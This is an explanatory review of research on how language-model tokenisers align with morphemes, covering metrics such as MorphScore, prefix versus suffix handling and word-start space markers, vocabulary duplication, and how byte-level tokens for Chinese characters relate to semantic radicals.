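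How a metric treats words kept as single tokens can affect the score more than where the tokeniser cuts. Most tokenisers store common words with the preceding space attached, since that is how words usually occur in text, but a test list contains bare words. Land and Meister (2026) found that, when whole words counted as correct, one English BPE tokeniser scored 0.19 on MorphScore without a leading space and 0.70 with one. When they excluded whole words, the scores were 0.11 and 0.13. Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore came from words that the tokeniser did not cut.

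Arnett and colleagues compared the settings in their 2025 version and found that the choice of settings changed the ranking of most tokenisers. They recommend dropping whole words and giving frequent words more weight, because these settings predicted model performance slightly better than the others. However, no setting predicted it well, as their results below show.

### Where the gold boundaries come from

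Gold standards come from several kinds of source, which do not always agree. Linguists compiled the CELEX databases for English, German and Dutch. *MorphyNet* (2021) draws on Wiktionary, a volunteer-written online dictionary. It has 10.1 million inflectional and 519,000 derivational entries in 15 languages, and their precision was above 98 per cent in a manual check. Poelman and colleagues nevertheless found questionable labels in its Italian and Mongolian data and left both languages out.

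The 2025 MorphScore uses treebanks, which are collections of sentences that linguists have annotated with grammatical information, including each word's dictionary form, such as *launch* for *launched*. A program takes the longest string shared by the word and its dictionary form as the stem and treats whatever comes before or after it as a prefix or suffix. The method takes few resources and works for many languages, but it fails on irregular words. The Afrikaans *is* has the dictionary form *wees*, so the rule would make *s* the stem. Arnett and colleagues therefore kept only words whose stem stays unchanged and whose parts join to give the exact spelling. This left too few words in Arabic, whose roots and patterns interlock, and in Vietnamese and Thai, which have few affixes.

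Some morpheme boundaries are unclear even to linguists. *Quoted* combines *quote* and *-ed*, which share one *e* in the spelling. The MorphScore list divides it into *quote* and *d*. In an example from *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, a Unigram tokeniser cut it into *quot* and *ed*, which counts as an error even though it keeps the suffix intact.

Sources also differ in how finely they divide words. *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (Stephen and Libovický, 2026) compares two entries for the German *Wolkenkratzer* (skyscraper, literally "cloud-scratcher"). CELEX divides it into *Wolke*, *n*, *kratz* and *er*, while MorphyNet leaves it whole. A tokeniser that cuts between *Wolken* and *kratzer* therefore matches a morpheme boundary in CELEX but not in MorphyNet.

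Stephen and Libovický propose a measure that needs no gold boundaries. It uses lists of words with grammatical labels, such as "verb" or "plural", which exist for 169 languages. A statistical method from machine translation estimates the probability *P*(*f* | *s*) that a token *s* goes with a label *f*. If a tokeniser usually keeps the plural ending separate, that ending will be strongly associated with "plural", which raises the average of these probabilities. Across tokenisers, one version of the measure had a rank correlation with boundary recall of 0.72 to 0.98 in nine of ten languages, and 0.15 in Hungarian. Its correlation with precision was weak or negative in most of the ten languages, so it can substitute only for recall.

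### Why complex languages score lower

Arnett and Bergen developed MorphScore to explain why language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones, such as English or Russian, where one ending often marks several grammatical features. They confirmed this gap in several ways, including a comparison of 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

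Researchers tested whether tokenisers match morphemes less well in agglutinative languages, and found the opposite. The average MorphScore was 66.3 per cent for 11 agglutinative languages and 53.3 per cent for 11 fusional ones. MorphScore also did not predict perplexity, but that regression had only 15 data points and could have detected only a strong relation.

They also found that agglutinative languages needed 3.5 per cent more tokens for the same content, but this did not correlate with perplexity. A measure of how evenly a text uses the vocabulary explained a small part of the gap.

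The last possible explanation was the amount of training data. Computers store a Latin letter in one byte and a Khmer character in three, and some languages need more letters to express the same content. Arnett and Bergen call the number of bytes a language needs, relative to English, its byte premium. A language with a premium of 3 needs 30 megabytes of text to match the content of 10 megabytes of English. Arnett and Bergen then examined Goldfish, a set of models whose developers had scaled the training text by byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative and 132.6 for fusional languages, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). They concluded that unequal data explains most of the gap, and that morphology as such does not make a language harder to learn.

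Poelman and colleagues dispute this. A difference that narrowly misses significance does not show that there is no difference, and the averages were 11 points apart. The Goldfish models also differed from the earlier ones in vocabulary size, tokeniser training data and the languages covered, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. A more basic problem with comparing perplexity across languages is that each model predicts a different text.

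These objections weaken the case that data size explains the gap, but they do not show that morphology does. Poelman and colleagues suggest another possibility, that agglutinative languages give a model more choices at each step. In translations of the same European Parliament debates, Finnish tokens had an average of 7.1 different neighbours within words, and English tokens 2.1. They did not test whether this number predicts how well models perform. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, takes an intermediate position, that the gap shrinks substantially after correction for text length and each language's share of the vocabulary.

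### The 70-language study

Arnett and colleagues re-examined the relation between alignment and performance in more languages. They built word lists from treebanks for 86 languages and kept the 70 that had at least 100 usable words. The lists range from 131 words for Malayalam to 31,281 for German. They then measured five tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.33 | 0.11 |
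| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| XGLM | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Llama 2 has the highest recall because it cuts many words into very small pieces. In Tamil it finds every boundary, but only 10 per cent of its cuts are correct. XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, finds 68 per cent of the Tamil boundaries, and 42 per cent of its cuts are correct.

To measure performance, the researchers collected published scores instead of running the models themselves. The tasks included XCOPA (choosing a cause or an effect), XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SIB-200 (identifying the topic of a text) and MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the correct agreement between subject and verb. The scores for XCOPA, XNLI and SIB-200 came from Llama 2, BLOOM and XGLM models, and those for MultiBLiMP came from Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

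Larger models do better, and so do models with more training text in the language being tested. The researchers therefore used a regression to predict each score from the model's size and the language's share of the training data, adjusting for task difficulty. They then added alignment to see whether the prediction improved.

The statistical model's fit improved with recall (χ² = 391.42, *p* < 0.001) but not with precision (χ² = −6.99, *p* = 1). Even so, the researchers attributed only 2.4 per cent of the variation in scores to alignment when measured by recall, and 0.5 per cent when measured by precision. The correlation was also slightly negative, with language models doing a little worse where tokens matched morphemes better. This held whether or not the researchers weighted words by frequency or dropped whole words.

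The negative χ² suggests a problem, because adding a variable cannot make a model fit the data worse if both versions are fitted by maximum likelihood. The procedure may not have suited this comparison, which makes the large value for recall less reliable too. The finding that the effect is small is more reliable.

The difference between recall and precision suggests why the correlation with recall is negative. Tokenisers cut words into small pieces when they have few tokens for a language, usually because their training text contained little of it. Those cuts raise recall, and the same shortage of text tends to make the model weak in that language. Recall may partly measure how badly a tokeniser covers a language. The regression adjusts for the share of training data, but for some models that share is an estimate, because the developers did not publish it.

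### Correlation and cause

The 70-language study is good evidence that these alignment scores do little to predict which existing model will do well in which language. It is much weaker evidence about whether a better-aligned tokeniser would improve a given model, because the models and languages differ in many other ways.

Languages such as Tamil and English differ in script, in the amount and quality of available text and in the number of tokens per word. Even if better alignment raised performance a little in every language, the correlation between the two across languages could be negative because the languages with the highest recall had the poorest training data. A positive correlation could also arise without any benefit from alignment, if a developer took more care over both the tokeniser and the training text.

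The choice of models adds to the difficulty. Only MultiBLiMP covers all 70 languages, and its scores come from Llama 3 and Gemma 3, whose tokenisers have the same average precision, 0.12. The comparison is therefore mostly between languages rather than between better and worse tokenisers for the same language. The treebanks also mainly supply inflected forms, so the study provides little evidence about derivation. Arnett and colleagues do not consider their results conclusive.

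Poelman and colleagues describe what a causal test would require. For each language, a researcher would train one model with a more aligned tokeniser and one with a less aligned tokeniser, keeping the architecture, training text and test text the same. The vocabulary size would have to suit the amount of text, because a large vocabulary leaves many tokens with too little training. The researcher would then compare the two models on a measure that does not depend on how each tokeniser splits the test text. Some researchers have since trained models this way. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) does so for Tagalog and adds a control with deliberately misplaced boundaries.

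## Why prefixes suffer more than suffixes

A tokeniser can cut a word at a morpheme boundary and still hide the stem from the model. Suppose it splits the new verb *untiktok*, "to unfollow on TikTok", into *un* and *tiktok*. This split would get a perfect boundary score, but in most tokenisers the *tiktok* inside *untiktok* and the word *tiktok* on its own are separate tokens with unrelated IDs. The noun *tiktoker* can avoid this problem because its first token can be the same as the token for *tiktok*.

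### The mark for the start of a word

The difference comes from the way tokenisers handle spaces. A program has to turn the model's output back into text and needs to know where the spaces go, so most tokenisers make a space part of the token that follows it. Researchers usually write this space as an underscore. The token *_tiktok* stands for the word after a space, and *tiktok* stands for the same letters inside a longer word. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely*, give this example:

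| Word | Tokens | Shares a token with the base? |
|---|---|---|
| *tiktok* | *_tiktok* | |
| *tiktoker* | *_tiktok*, *er* | yes |
| *untiktok* | *_un*, *tiktok* | no |

In *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's tokeniser cuts *beatable* into *_beat* (number 3786) and *able* (3085), and *unbeatable* into *_un* (4895), *beat* (19442) and *able* (3085). The suffix has the same number in both words, but the stem's number changes when the prefix is added.

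Researchers report that tokenisers rarely split a prefixed word cleanly into prefix and stem. Usually the stem breaks up as well, because a stem inside a word needs its own token, which enters the vocabulary only if the stem occurs often enough inside longer words. BERT's tokeniser has whole tokens for *true* and *estimate*, but it cuts *untrue* into *un*, *tr* and *ue*, and *overestimate* into *over*, *est* and *imate*.

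Merging can damage the prefix too. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) lists the tokens that the tokeniser of Bielik, a Polish language model, produces for verbs built on *kazać* ("to order"). The tokeniser cuts *pokazać* ("to show") into *pok*, *aza* and *ć*, and *zakazać* ("to forbid") into *zak*, *aza* and *ć*. In both, the first token joins the prefix (*po-* or *za-*) to the first letter of the stem. In *przekazać* ("to hand over"), the tokeniser cuts the prefix *prze-* in two. Only the infinitive ending *-ć* has its own token in all these verbs.

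Losing a prefix may do more harm than losing a suffix. Gow-Smith and colleagues argue that prefixes always affect a word's meaning, while some suffixes only change its grammatical role. A model that misses the *-ly* in an adverb can often infer the word's role from the rest of the sentence, but a model that misses an *un-* takes the word to mean its opposite.

Prefixes are at a disadvantage only when a tokeniser marks the start of the word. Some tokenisers, including that of the original GPT, mark the end instead. Jacobs and Pinter (2022), in *Lost in Space Marking*, point out that *neoconservative* can then share a token with *conservative*, but *polynomials* cannot share one with *polynomial*. A compound such as *thunderstorm* can share a token with *thunder* if the start is marked, or with *storm* if the end is marked.

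English has more suffixes than prefixes, which seems to favour marking the start of words, but Jacobs and Pinter found more morphemes in the vocabulary of a tokeniser that marked the end. They trained Unigram tokenisers with 32,000 tokens on a million sentences from Wikipedia, then counted how many of 18,794 English morphemes had their own entry, whether or not the tokenisers used it in text. The tokeniser that marked word starts had 27 per cent of them and the one that marked word ends had 32 per cent. Together they covered 42 per cent, so each had many morphemes that the other lacked. The difference almost disappeared (28 against 29 per cent) when the researchers separated punctuation from words before training.

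### Writing new words with a prefix or a suffix

Lerner and Yvon tested whether prefixed words are harder for a model to write because they don't share a token with their base word. They gave the model a definition and asked for the word. The expected answer to "Not lightfast" was *unlightfast*, and the expected answer to "In a lightfast manner" was *lightfastly*. The French versions used *in-* and *-ment*, so *démontable* ("that can be dismantled") gave *indémontable* and *démontablement*. Each adjective appeared with both affixes, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly.

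The real adjectives came from MorphyNet, 14,455 in English and 2,313 in French. A program that imitates the letter patterns of real adjectives generated 29,177 English and 8,507 French nonce words, such as *orionful* and *géniable*. Lerner and Yvon left out adjectives whose spelling changes when an affix is added, such as *easy* and *noble*, so the correct answer was always the affix plus the unchanged base.

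They tested four sizes of BLOOM, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) They also tested the 1.3-billion-parameter CroissantLLM, trained on equal amounts of English and French, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.16 per cent French. Each prompt contained five solved examples, in one of three forms:

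- **Mixed:** each example could have either the prefix or the suffix.
- **Same affix:** all five examples had the affix that the answer needed.
- **Same affix with a space:** the examples, and the expected answer, had a space between affix and base, as in *un lightfast*.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for prefixes first and then for suffixes.

| Model and word list | Mixed | Same affix | Same affix with a space |
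|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B, French adjectives | 26.2 / 56.0 | 65.5 / 74.6 | 99.5 / 99.6 |
| BLOOM-560M, French adjectives | 0.5 / 23.0 | 5.5 / 45.7 | 97.0 / 99.3 |
| BLOOM-560M, English adjectives | 10.5 / 47.7 | 56.1 / 77.1 | 99.8 / 99.6 |
| CroissantLLM, French adjectives | 4.7 / 35.6 | 37.1 / 75.4 | 99.1 / 94.7 |
| Llama 2, French adjectives | 54.9 / 56.5 | 88.9 / 71.7 | 99.4 / 99.0 |
| Llama 2, French nonce words | 59.7 / 39.0 | 86.8 / 52.3 | 98.8 / 98.8 |

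With mixed examples, results were better for suffixes than for prefixes in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and word list. Typical errors in the prefixed words were extra letters, hyphens and spaces, as in *incgrandiose*, *in-onirique* and *in cognitive*. A model that reuses the token it has just read would be expected to make the last of these errors, because that token includes a space.

When all five examples had the same affix, models did better on prefixes than on suffixes in nine of the 24 combinations, including all four for Llama 2. Llama 2 also did far better on French prefixes than CroissantLLM, whose training data contained a much larger share of French. The task may therefore depend more on a model's general ability to rewrite a string in other tokens than on its knowledge of the language.

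With the mixed examples, the model also had to work out from the definition which affix to use. For BLOOM-7.1B and French prefixes, using only examples with the right affix added 39 points, and the space added another 34. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from the change in tokens.

### Why the space makes the task easy

All five examples begin with *un*, and the word *lightfast* appears in the prompt just before the answer. With the space in place, a model only has to write *un* and copy the tokens of *lightfast*, which is why even BLOOM-560M could do it almost perfectly.

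The model could follow the instructions and reproduce an unfamiliar base, and it failed mainly when it had to write the base in different tokens. This is good evidence that the change in tokens is what makes the ordinary version difficult. BLOOM's tokeniser, for example, splits *pluvial* into *_pluv* and *ial*, but it normally splits *unpluvial* into *_un*, *pl*, *uv* and *ial*.

Lerner and Yvon's result does not show that a model trained on morphemes would write better. They did not retrain the models, which kept their original vocabularies. The parts of an answer such as *un lightfast* also have to be joined afterwards, and a translation or an essay written this way would need a rule for telling affixes from ordinary words. Lerner and Yvon say they know of no method for dividing words into morphemes that works for every language.

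Suffixed words also improved with the space, from 74.6 to 99.6 per cent for BLOOM-7.1B in French. The mark at the start of the word cannot explain this, since a suffixed word can keep the base's token. However, a tokeniser might cut *lightfastly* into *_light* and *fastly*, and across all models and word lists the answers with suffixes reused the base's tokens only 63 per cent of the time. The space removed this problem as well, so the improvement it brought is larger than the harm done by the mark alone.

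The study also covers only one prefix and one suffix for each language, and the two have different functions: *un-* negates an adjective, while *-ly* turns it into an adverb. Some of the gap with mixed examples could come from these particular affixes, but the near-perfect scores for both in the last column make this less likely to be the main cause.

### How the two embeddings of a string become similar

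Models do produce some correct prefixed words, with no space between prefix and base. Lerner and Yvon explain this by noting that training gives *_tiktok* and *tiktok* similar embeddings. The model can then write *_un* and continue with *tiktok*, the unmarked token whose embedding is close to that of the base.

To test this, they took every string that has both a marked and an unmarked entry in a model's vocabulary. For each marked token, they found the unmarked token with the most similar embedding, measured by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The score is the percentage of marked tokens whose closest match was the same string.

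| Model | Strings with both entries | Unmarked tokens searched | Closest token is the same string |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | 3,771 | 14,296 | 71.9% |
| BLOOM-7.1B (Latin letters only) | 13,365 | 111,326 | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 | 5,272 | 15,590 | 83.0% |

A random choice would be right less than once in ten thousand tries. The similarity also grew during training, with CroissantLLM's score rising from 55.2 per cent after 300 billion tokens to 71.9 per cent after 3 trillion.

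Models probably learn some of this from ordinary text. If a tokeniser marks a word only when it follows a space, the same word after an opening quotation mark or bracket gets the unmarked token. A model therefore sees both forms of a common word in similar contexts, but it has fewer chances to connect the two forms of a rare word.

It is less certain whether the similar embeddings make prefixed words possible. The similarity score had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on prefixes across the four sizes of BLOOM, and 0.34 across versions of CroissantLLM saved during training, or about 41 and 11 per cent of the variation. Larger models and models with more training also improve at most other tasks, so similarity and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other. The explanation also covers only strings that have both a marked and an unmarked entry. In *unpluvial*, the model has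 to replace the single token *_pluv* with *pl* and *uv*, and no single unmarked token corresponds to it.

Models seem to read unusual tokens more easily than they write them. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) compared models' results on a range of tasks when text was split in the usual way and in unusual ways, such as *_* and *cat* instead of *_cat*. It concludes that models are robust to such changes. A model that recognises a word from unfamiliar tokens may still have trouble writing the word with those tokens.

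### Removing the mark

If the space mark is what separates the stem after a prefix from the same word standing alone, developers could stop attaching spaces to words. Gow-Smith and colleagues (2022) changed BPE and Unigram so that every space became its own token, which gives the string *beat* the same token number with or without a space before it. They trained the tokenisers on a million sentences from English Wikipedia, with 16,000 tokens each, and compared the resulting splits with four lists of words divided into morphemes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average F1 rose from 43.0 to 50.9 for BPE and from 59.7 to 62.4 for Unigram.

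The ordinary Unigram tokeniser cut *unicycle* into *un*, *i* and *cycle*, where *un* suggests a negation. Unigram without the mark gave *uni* and *cycle*. But on a list with separate scores for prefixed and suffixed words, removing the mark improved Unigram's results on prefixes and worsened them on suffixes.

Separate space tokens also make a text longer. In *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues (2024) left out the spaces altogether, using WordPiece, the relative of BPE that BERT uses. With the word-boundary mark, WordPiece cut *nonmultiplayer* into *non*, *m*, *ult*, *ipl* and *ayer*. Without it, the tokens were *non*, *multi* and *player*, but nothing showed that they formed a single word. WordPiece still cut some words badly, such as *undesirable*, which became *und*, *es*, *ira* and *ble*.

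They trained 35 models in English and Finnish, with about 6 million to 370 million parameters. The table gives some of the English results, in points out of 100.

| Task | Tokeniser | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a single derived word | with mark | 65.7 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| | without mark | 66.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| Subject area of a paper's title | with mark | 19.5 | 31.2 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
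| | without mark | 23.6 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| Finding names in text | with mark | 54.3 | 68.9 | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| | without mark | 53.6 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 81.5 |

Removing the mark improved results on single derived words by about one point at every model size. On titles, it improved results by 12 points in the second-smallest model and by almost nothing in the largest, which had also trained on far more text. Finding names became slightly harder for all but the largest models. Gow-Smith and colleagues suggest this is because the parts of a new name give no clue to what it refers to. In Finnish, the two tokenisers performed about equally well.

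The researchers then tried seven ways of restoring word-boundary information to the model, such as adding a vector to each token's embedding to mark whether the token began a word. None clearly helped. All these models were encoders, which classify text rather than write it. A chatbot has to produce spaces, so its developer cannot simply discard them.

### One entry for each word

Land and Meister looked for a way to keep the spaces recoverable without storing words twice. They found widespread duplication in cl100k, GPT-4's tokeniser. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, 3,784 have a token of their own, and these average 4.2 forms each, such as *the*, *The* and *THE* with and without a leading space. Another 5,178 words are a single token in one form and several tokens in the other. For example, a tokeniser may keep *_together* whole but cut *together* into *to* and *gether* when no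 space precedes it.

In tokenisers trained for six languages, each with a vocabulary of 34,685 tokens, the share of entries with a twin that differed only by a leading space ranged from 18 per cent in Russian to 39 per cent in Korean. These percentages count both twins, so removing one of each pair would free about half that share of the vocabulary.

One method places a marker on both sides of every word and treats two neighbouring markers as a space. If a dot stands for the marker, *the cat* becomes •the••cat•. After a quotation mark the word is still •the•, so the tokeniser needs only one entry for it. Other versions also mark punctuation and numbers, and one adds codes for capital letters so that *The* and *THE* can use the entry for *the*.

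Land and Meister trained 298-million-parameter models with the ordinary tokeniser and with three of the marker schemes, three times each. They measured how well the models predict text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The table gives the results for BPE.

| Tokeniser | English | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with leading spaces | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Markers on words | −0.0085 | −0.0071 | +0.0003 |
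| Markers on words, punctuation and numbers | −0.0053 | −0.0068 | +0.0003 |
| The same, with codes for capitals | −0.0060 | −0.0081 | +0.0003 |

All the English and Russian gains were statistically significant, and a variant of Unigram gave gains of a similar size. The best BPE results were about 1.0 per cent better in English and 1.5 per cent better in Russian. These gains are small, but several times the 0.15 per cent difference between Unigram and BPE in Land's English models. The version with markers on words alone gave the best English result for BPE even though each token covered about 9 per cent less text, so the gains do not come from encoding text in fewer tokens.

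The markers do little for affixes, however. A token at the start of a word has a marker only on its left, and one at the end only on its right. *Tiktok* alone is •tiktok•, while *tiktoker* would begin with •tiktok and *untiktok* would end with tiktok•. Neither derived word shares a token with the base, so suffixed words lose the advantage they had before. Land and Meister acknowledge that one subword can still have up to four vocabulary entries. The effect on English MorphScore depends on how whole words are scored, because the BPE tokenisers with markers kept about 65 per cent of the test words whole and the ordinary one only 8 per cent. When whole words counted as correct, the marked tokenisers scored about 0.66 and the ordinary one 0.19. On split words alone, the marked tokenisers scored 0.05 and the ordinary one 0.11, although these two figures cover different words.

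The English and Russian gains are therefore evidence that storing common words twice hurts the model, but not that tokens should match morphemes. Land and Meister also cannot separate the effect of removing duplicates from the effect of showing the model where words begin and end. The Korean result adds to the doubt, because Korean had the most duplicates but gained nothing. Land and Meister tested only one size of model and have no explanation for the difference between languages.

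### Tokenisers in current commercial models

OpenAI's older tokeniser, cl100k, has 100,277 tokens, and o200k, which GPT-5 uses, has 200,019, according to the *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages. A larger vocabulary can include unmarked entries for more stems, but a stem's marked and unmarked entries remain separate.

GPT-6 probably uses the same tokeniser as GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports an experiment by William Liu, who sent 31 test texts to seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. The token counts were identical for every text, with a total of 44,794 for each model. OpenAI had not confirmed that the tokenisers were the same.

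Less is known about Anthropic's Claude models. Willison noted in 2024 that the company had not published a tokeniser. According to an Anthropic paper quoted in *Capitalization tokens* (2025), a page of notes, Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokeniser has two special tokens for capital letters. Land and Meister took the idea for their boundary markers from Land's attempt to reconstruct Claude's tokeniser from the outside, though their scheme differs from the one he described. Claude may therefore avoid some of the duplication found in cl100k.

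Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It said the new tokeniser improved how the model processes text and could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. Willison counted 1.46 times as many for one long prompt and 1.08 times as many for a 30-page document. These totals do not show where the tokeniser splits words, so we cannot tell from them whether a prefixed word now shares a token with its base.

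## Chinese characters: byte tokens and semantic radicals

A badly placed token boundary in English falls between two letters, but in Chinese it can fall inside a single character, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, uses three bytes for most Chinese characters. A token that covers only two of those bytes doesn't correspond to any visible part of the character. It can still be a clue to meaning because of the order in which Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, arranges Chinese characters.

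### Why related characters begin with the same bytes

Unicode gives every character a number. It sorts Chinese characters by radical, starting with the radicals that take the fewest strokes to write, and then by the number of strokes in the rest of the character (Wu, Stratos and Xu, 2024, *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*). There are many exceptions, and later additions to Unicode start new sequences. But tea (茶) and stem (茎), which both have the grass radical, have nearby numbers, 8336 and 830e in hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte.

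UTF-8 turns this number into three bytes, using a format that Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) describe in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* UTF-8 splits the number's 16 binary digits into groups of four, six and six, then puts the marker 1110 before the first group and 10 before each of the others. For tea the groups are 1000, 001100 and 110110, which gives the bytes e8, 8c and b6. For stem they are 1000, 001100 and 001110, which gives e8, 8c and 8e.

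Only the last six binary digits differ, and these have 64 possible values, so Chinese characters fall into runs of 64 that share their first two bytes. The characters under one radical rarely fill an exact number of runs, so a run can contain the end of one radical and the start of the next.

| Character | Meaning | Radical | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 茶 | tea | grass | e8 8c b6 |
| 茎 | stem | grass | e8 8c 8e |
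| 驮 | load on a pack animal | horse | e9 a9 ae |
| 骆 | camel | horse | e9 aa 86 |
| 骶 | tailbone | bone | e9 aa b6 |

Camel and load share a radical but not their second byte. Camel and tailbone share their first two bytes but not a radical.

Many Chinese characters share their first two bytes, so byte-pair encoding often merges those bytes into one token. GPT-4's tokeniser splits 茶 (tea) into e88c and b6, and 茎 (stem) into e88c and 8e, so the model receives the same first token for both. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary has a single token for 茶 but still splits 茎 in two, so the characters no longer share a token.

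### How good a clue the first token is

Haslett measured how often characters that begin with the same bytes or the same token share a semantic radical. He paired each of 4,895 characters with 1,000 others, chosen either at random or because they shared those first bytes or that first token.

| What the two characters share | Pairs with the same semantic radical |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random pairs) | about 2% |
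| First byte | 11% |
| First two bytes | 84% |
| First GPT-4 token | 70% |
| First GPT-4o token | 94% |
| First Llama 3 token | 92% |

GPT-4's figure is probably lower because its tokeniser splits some characters, including the one for camel, into three single bytes, and the first byte alone is a poor clue. The token figures exclude characters that have their own token. GPT-4 splits 89 per cent of the 4,895 characters into several tokens, Llama 3 splits 64 per cent and GPT-4o splits 57 per cent.

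Tokens also carry information about meaning in other languages, even where they don't match morphemes. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai examined 41 languages with the tokenisers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They compared words that share a token, such as *baton* and *bathe*, with words that share a string of similar length, such as *baton* and *glutton*, and with random pairs. They measured closeness in meaning with FastText and word2vec, two older methods that give similar vectors to words found in similar contexts. Words that shared a token were closer in meaning than words in the other two groups, and shared morphemes explained only part of this. The program that identified the morphemes makes mistakes, so some of the remainder may come from morphemes it missed.

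GPT-4's tokens were uninformative in scripts other than the Latin alphabet, and GPT-4o's were better. For example, 63 per cent of the words in Haslett and Cai's Arabic sample begin with the same byte, so a token that holds only this byte carries almost no information.

### What models do when the clue is wrong

If a model learns that characters with the same first token tend to have related meanings, it should make mistakes with pairs like camel and tailbone. Haslett tested this on GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. He gave each character four partners, which he matched for frequency as closely as he could. For GPT-4o and camel, they were:

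| Partner of 骆 (camel) | Same radical | Same first token |
|---|---|---|
| 骐 (spotted horse) | yes | yes |
| 骶 (tailbone) | no | yes |
| 驸 (extra horse) | yes | no |
| 隼 (falcon) | no | no |

This design separates the effect of the radical from that of the token. There were 5,144 pairs for GPT-4 but 816 for Llama 3 and 520 for GPT-4o, because those two models' tokenisers split fewer characters.

In **Experiment 1**, Haslett asked the models whether two characters contain the same semantic radical. All three answered "yes" more often when the characters did, so the models had some knowledge of radicals. They also answered "yes" more often when the characters shared a first token, whether or not they shared a radical. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were even more likely to answer "yes" to pairs like camel and tailbone than to pairs like camel and extra horse (*p* = 0.006 for GPT-4o and *p* < 0.001 for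 Llama 3). Haslett attributes this to the rarity of the characters that these two tokenisers still split. The token effect remained after he adjusted for the characters' similarity in meaning, as measured by FastText.

A question about radicals might lead a model to rely on a character's form more than usual. **Experiment 2** therefore used the same pairs but asked only how similar the meanings were, on a scale from 1 to 5. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Haslett averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. GPT-4's rating for camel and load, for example, was 4.22. All three models gave higher ratings to pairs of characters with the same first token, again after adjustment for radical and FastText similarity.

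In **Experiment 3**, the models had to pick which of five characters was unlike the others. Four of them shared both a radical and a first token, and the fifth was one of the four kinds of partner. One group given to GPT-4 contained the characters for camel, good horse, reddish horse, arrogant (骄, which also has the horse radical) and load. Load begins with a different token, but GPT-4 gave it a probability below 0.001 of being the odd one out. Overall, the models were less likely to pick the fifth character if it shared the others' first token. For GPT-4o and Llama 3, sharing the token reduced a character's chance of being picked more than sharing the radical did (*p* = 0.007 and 0.043), although these tests used only 75 and 134 sets of characters.

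The three experiments are good evidence that these models treated a shared token as a sign of shared meaning. But Haslett tested the models on isolated characters, and he expects the effect to be smaller in a sentence, where other words help settle the meaning. The experiments also don't show whether the token affects the model while it answers or only shaped what the model learned in training.

### Whole-character tokens hide radicals too

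A larger vocabulary that gave every character its own token would prevent characters from sharing a misleading first token, but also from sharing a helpful one. **Experiment 4** therefore repeated the question about radicals, comparing characters that are a single token with characters that the tokeniser cuts into three single bytes. One single-token pair is time (时) and star (星), which share the sun radical. **Experiment 5** repeated the odd-one-out task with the same two kinds of character.

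The table gives the average probability of the correct answer when the pair shared a radical (Experiment 4) and when the fifth character had a different radical from the others (Experiment 5).

| Test | Model | One token | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that the radicals match | GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.986 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.999 |
| Picks the character with a different radical | GPT-4 | 0.409 | 0.987 |
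| | GPT-4o | 0.589 | 0.998 |

Llama 3 could not be included because its tokeniser splits only three of the 4,895 characters into single bytes. The GPT-4o results for three tokens are based on 17 pairs and nine groups, while the GPT-4 results are based on more than a thousand of each.

The models did much worse on characters that have their own token. These tend to be common characters, which the models had seen more often in training, so they should have been easier. Haslett concludes that longer tokens will not solve the problem, because a token for a whole character hides the radical just as a token for *government* hides *govern*.

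The low scores for one-token characters support this conclusion. The high scores for three-token characters are weaker evidence that single bytes help a model recognise radicals. Characters with the same radical nearly always share their first byte, so nearly all the same-radical pairs in the three-token group also shared a first token. A model could have answered "yes" because their first tokens matched.

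Haslett's own figures allow a rough estimate of how well this shortcut would work. About 2 per cent of random pairs share a radical, and 11 per cent of pairs with the same first byte do. If nearly all pairs with the same radical have the same first byte, then the share of random pairs with the same first byte is about

0.02 / 0.11 ≈ 0.18

A model that ignored radicals and answered "yes" whenever the first tokens matched would be right on almost every same-radical pair and about four-fifths of the others. Experiment 1 suggests that the models use this shortcut. The experiment's misleading pairs for GPT-4 included camel and sheath (鞘), which share only the byte e9.

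The odd-one-out results are harder to explain by the first byte alone. A model using only that byte could not tell the odd character from the rest in about a fifth of the groups, yet GPT-4 picked it with an average probability of 0.987. GPT-4 may also have used the second byte, which is a much better clue.

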